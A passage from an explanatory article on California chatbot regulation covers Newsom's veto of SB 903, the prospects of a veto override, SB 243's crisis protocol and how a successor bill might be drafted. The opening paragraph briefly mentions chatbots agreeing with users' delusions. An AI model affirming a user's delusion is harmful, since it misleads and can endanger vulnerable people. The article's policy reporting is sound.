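The rules for general-purpose chatbots are largely unchanged. Newsom didn't want SB 903 to cover them, and AB 1979 is mainly about health care. For adults, the most direct protection is still SB 243's crisis protocol, which doesn't apply when a chatbot agrees with a user's delusion unless the user also mentions suicide or self-harm.

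Some app makers seem comfortable with rules of that kind. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that Tom Pickett, who runs Headspace, which has a mental health chatbot called Ebb, said SB 243 struck a "reasonable balance" and might improve companies that lacked proper protocols. His comment wasn't about SB 903, and a company that already has such protocols loses little when the state requires them of its competitors.

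### Could the bill come back?

The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 Assembly members and 27 senators. SB 903 had passed with far more votes than that. But defying a governor is harder than voting for a popular bill, and CalMatters (2024) reported that the Legislature hadn't overridden a veto since 1979. Newsom vetoed 183 bills in 2024 alone.

Timing also made an override unlikely. A joint rule published by the California State Assembly (2024) gives lawmakers 60 days to consider a veto, not counting days when both houses are in recess. They had finished their regular work a month before Newsom acted, and the two-year session expired on November 30 without an override vote, so SB 903 is dead. On December 4, CalMatters still listed the bill as "In Progress" with the veto awaiting consideration, but that status is out of date.

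The next session opens on December 7, 2026, so no legislator could have introduced a successor before then. Anyone who wants to try has an encouraging precedent. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots because he thought it was too broad. Axios reported that the advocacy group Common Sense Media blamed lobbying by technology companies and promised to return with a new version. Eleven months later, Newsom signed SB 1119.

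A new version of SB 903 could answer the governor's objections fairly easily. It could exclude general-purpose chatbots that nobody offers as treatment. It could also let a clinician approve a screening tool once, and require individual review only for patients who are at risk or whom the software directs away from care. The union might not accept the second change, since it would leave most triage to software. A bill with only the advertising ban would probably face less opposition, because the opponents' published complaints were mostly about clinics.

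A future bill may not have to meet Newsom's objections, because he leaves office in January 2027 and his successor will decide whether to sign it. CBS News' *Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit* (2026) reported that Newsom said he would work with legislative leaders to prevent a complete policy reset. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, a year later than SB 903 would have.
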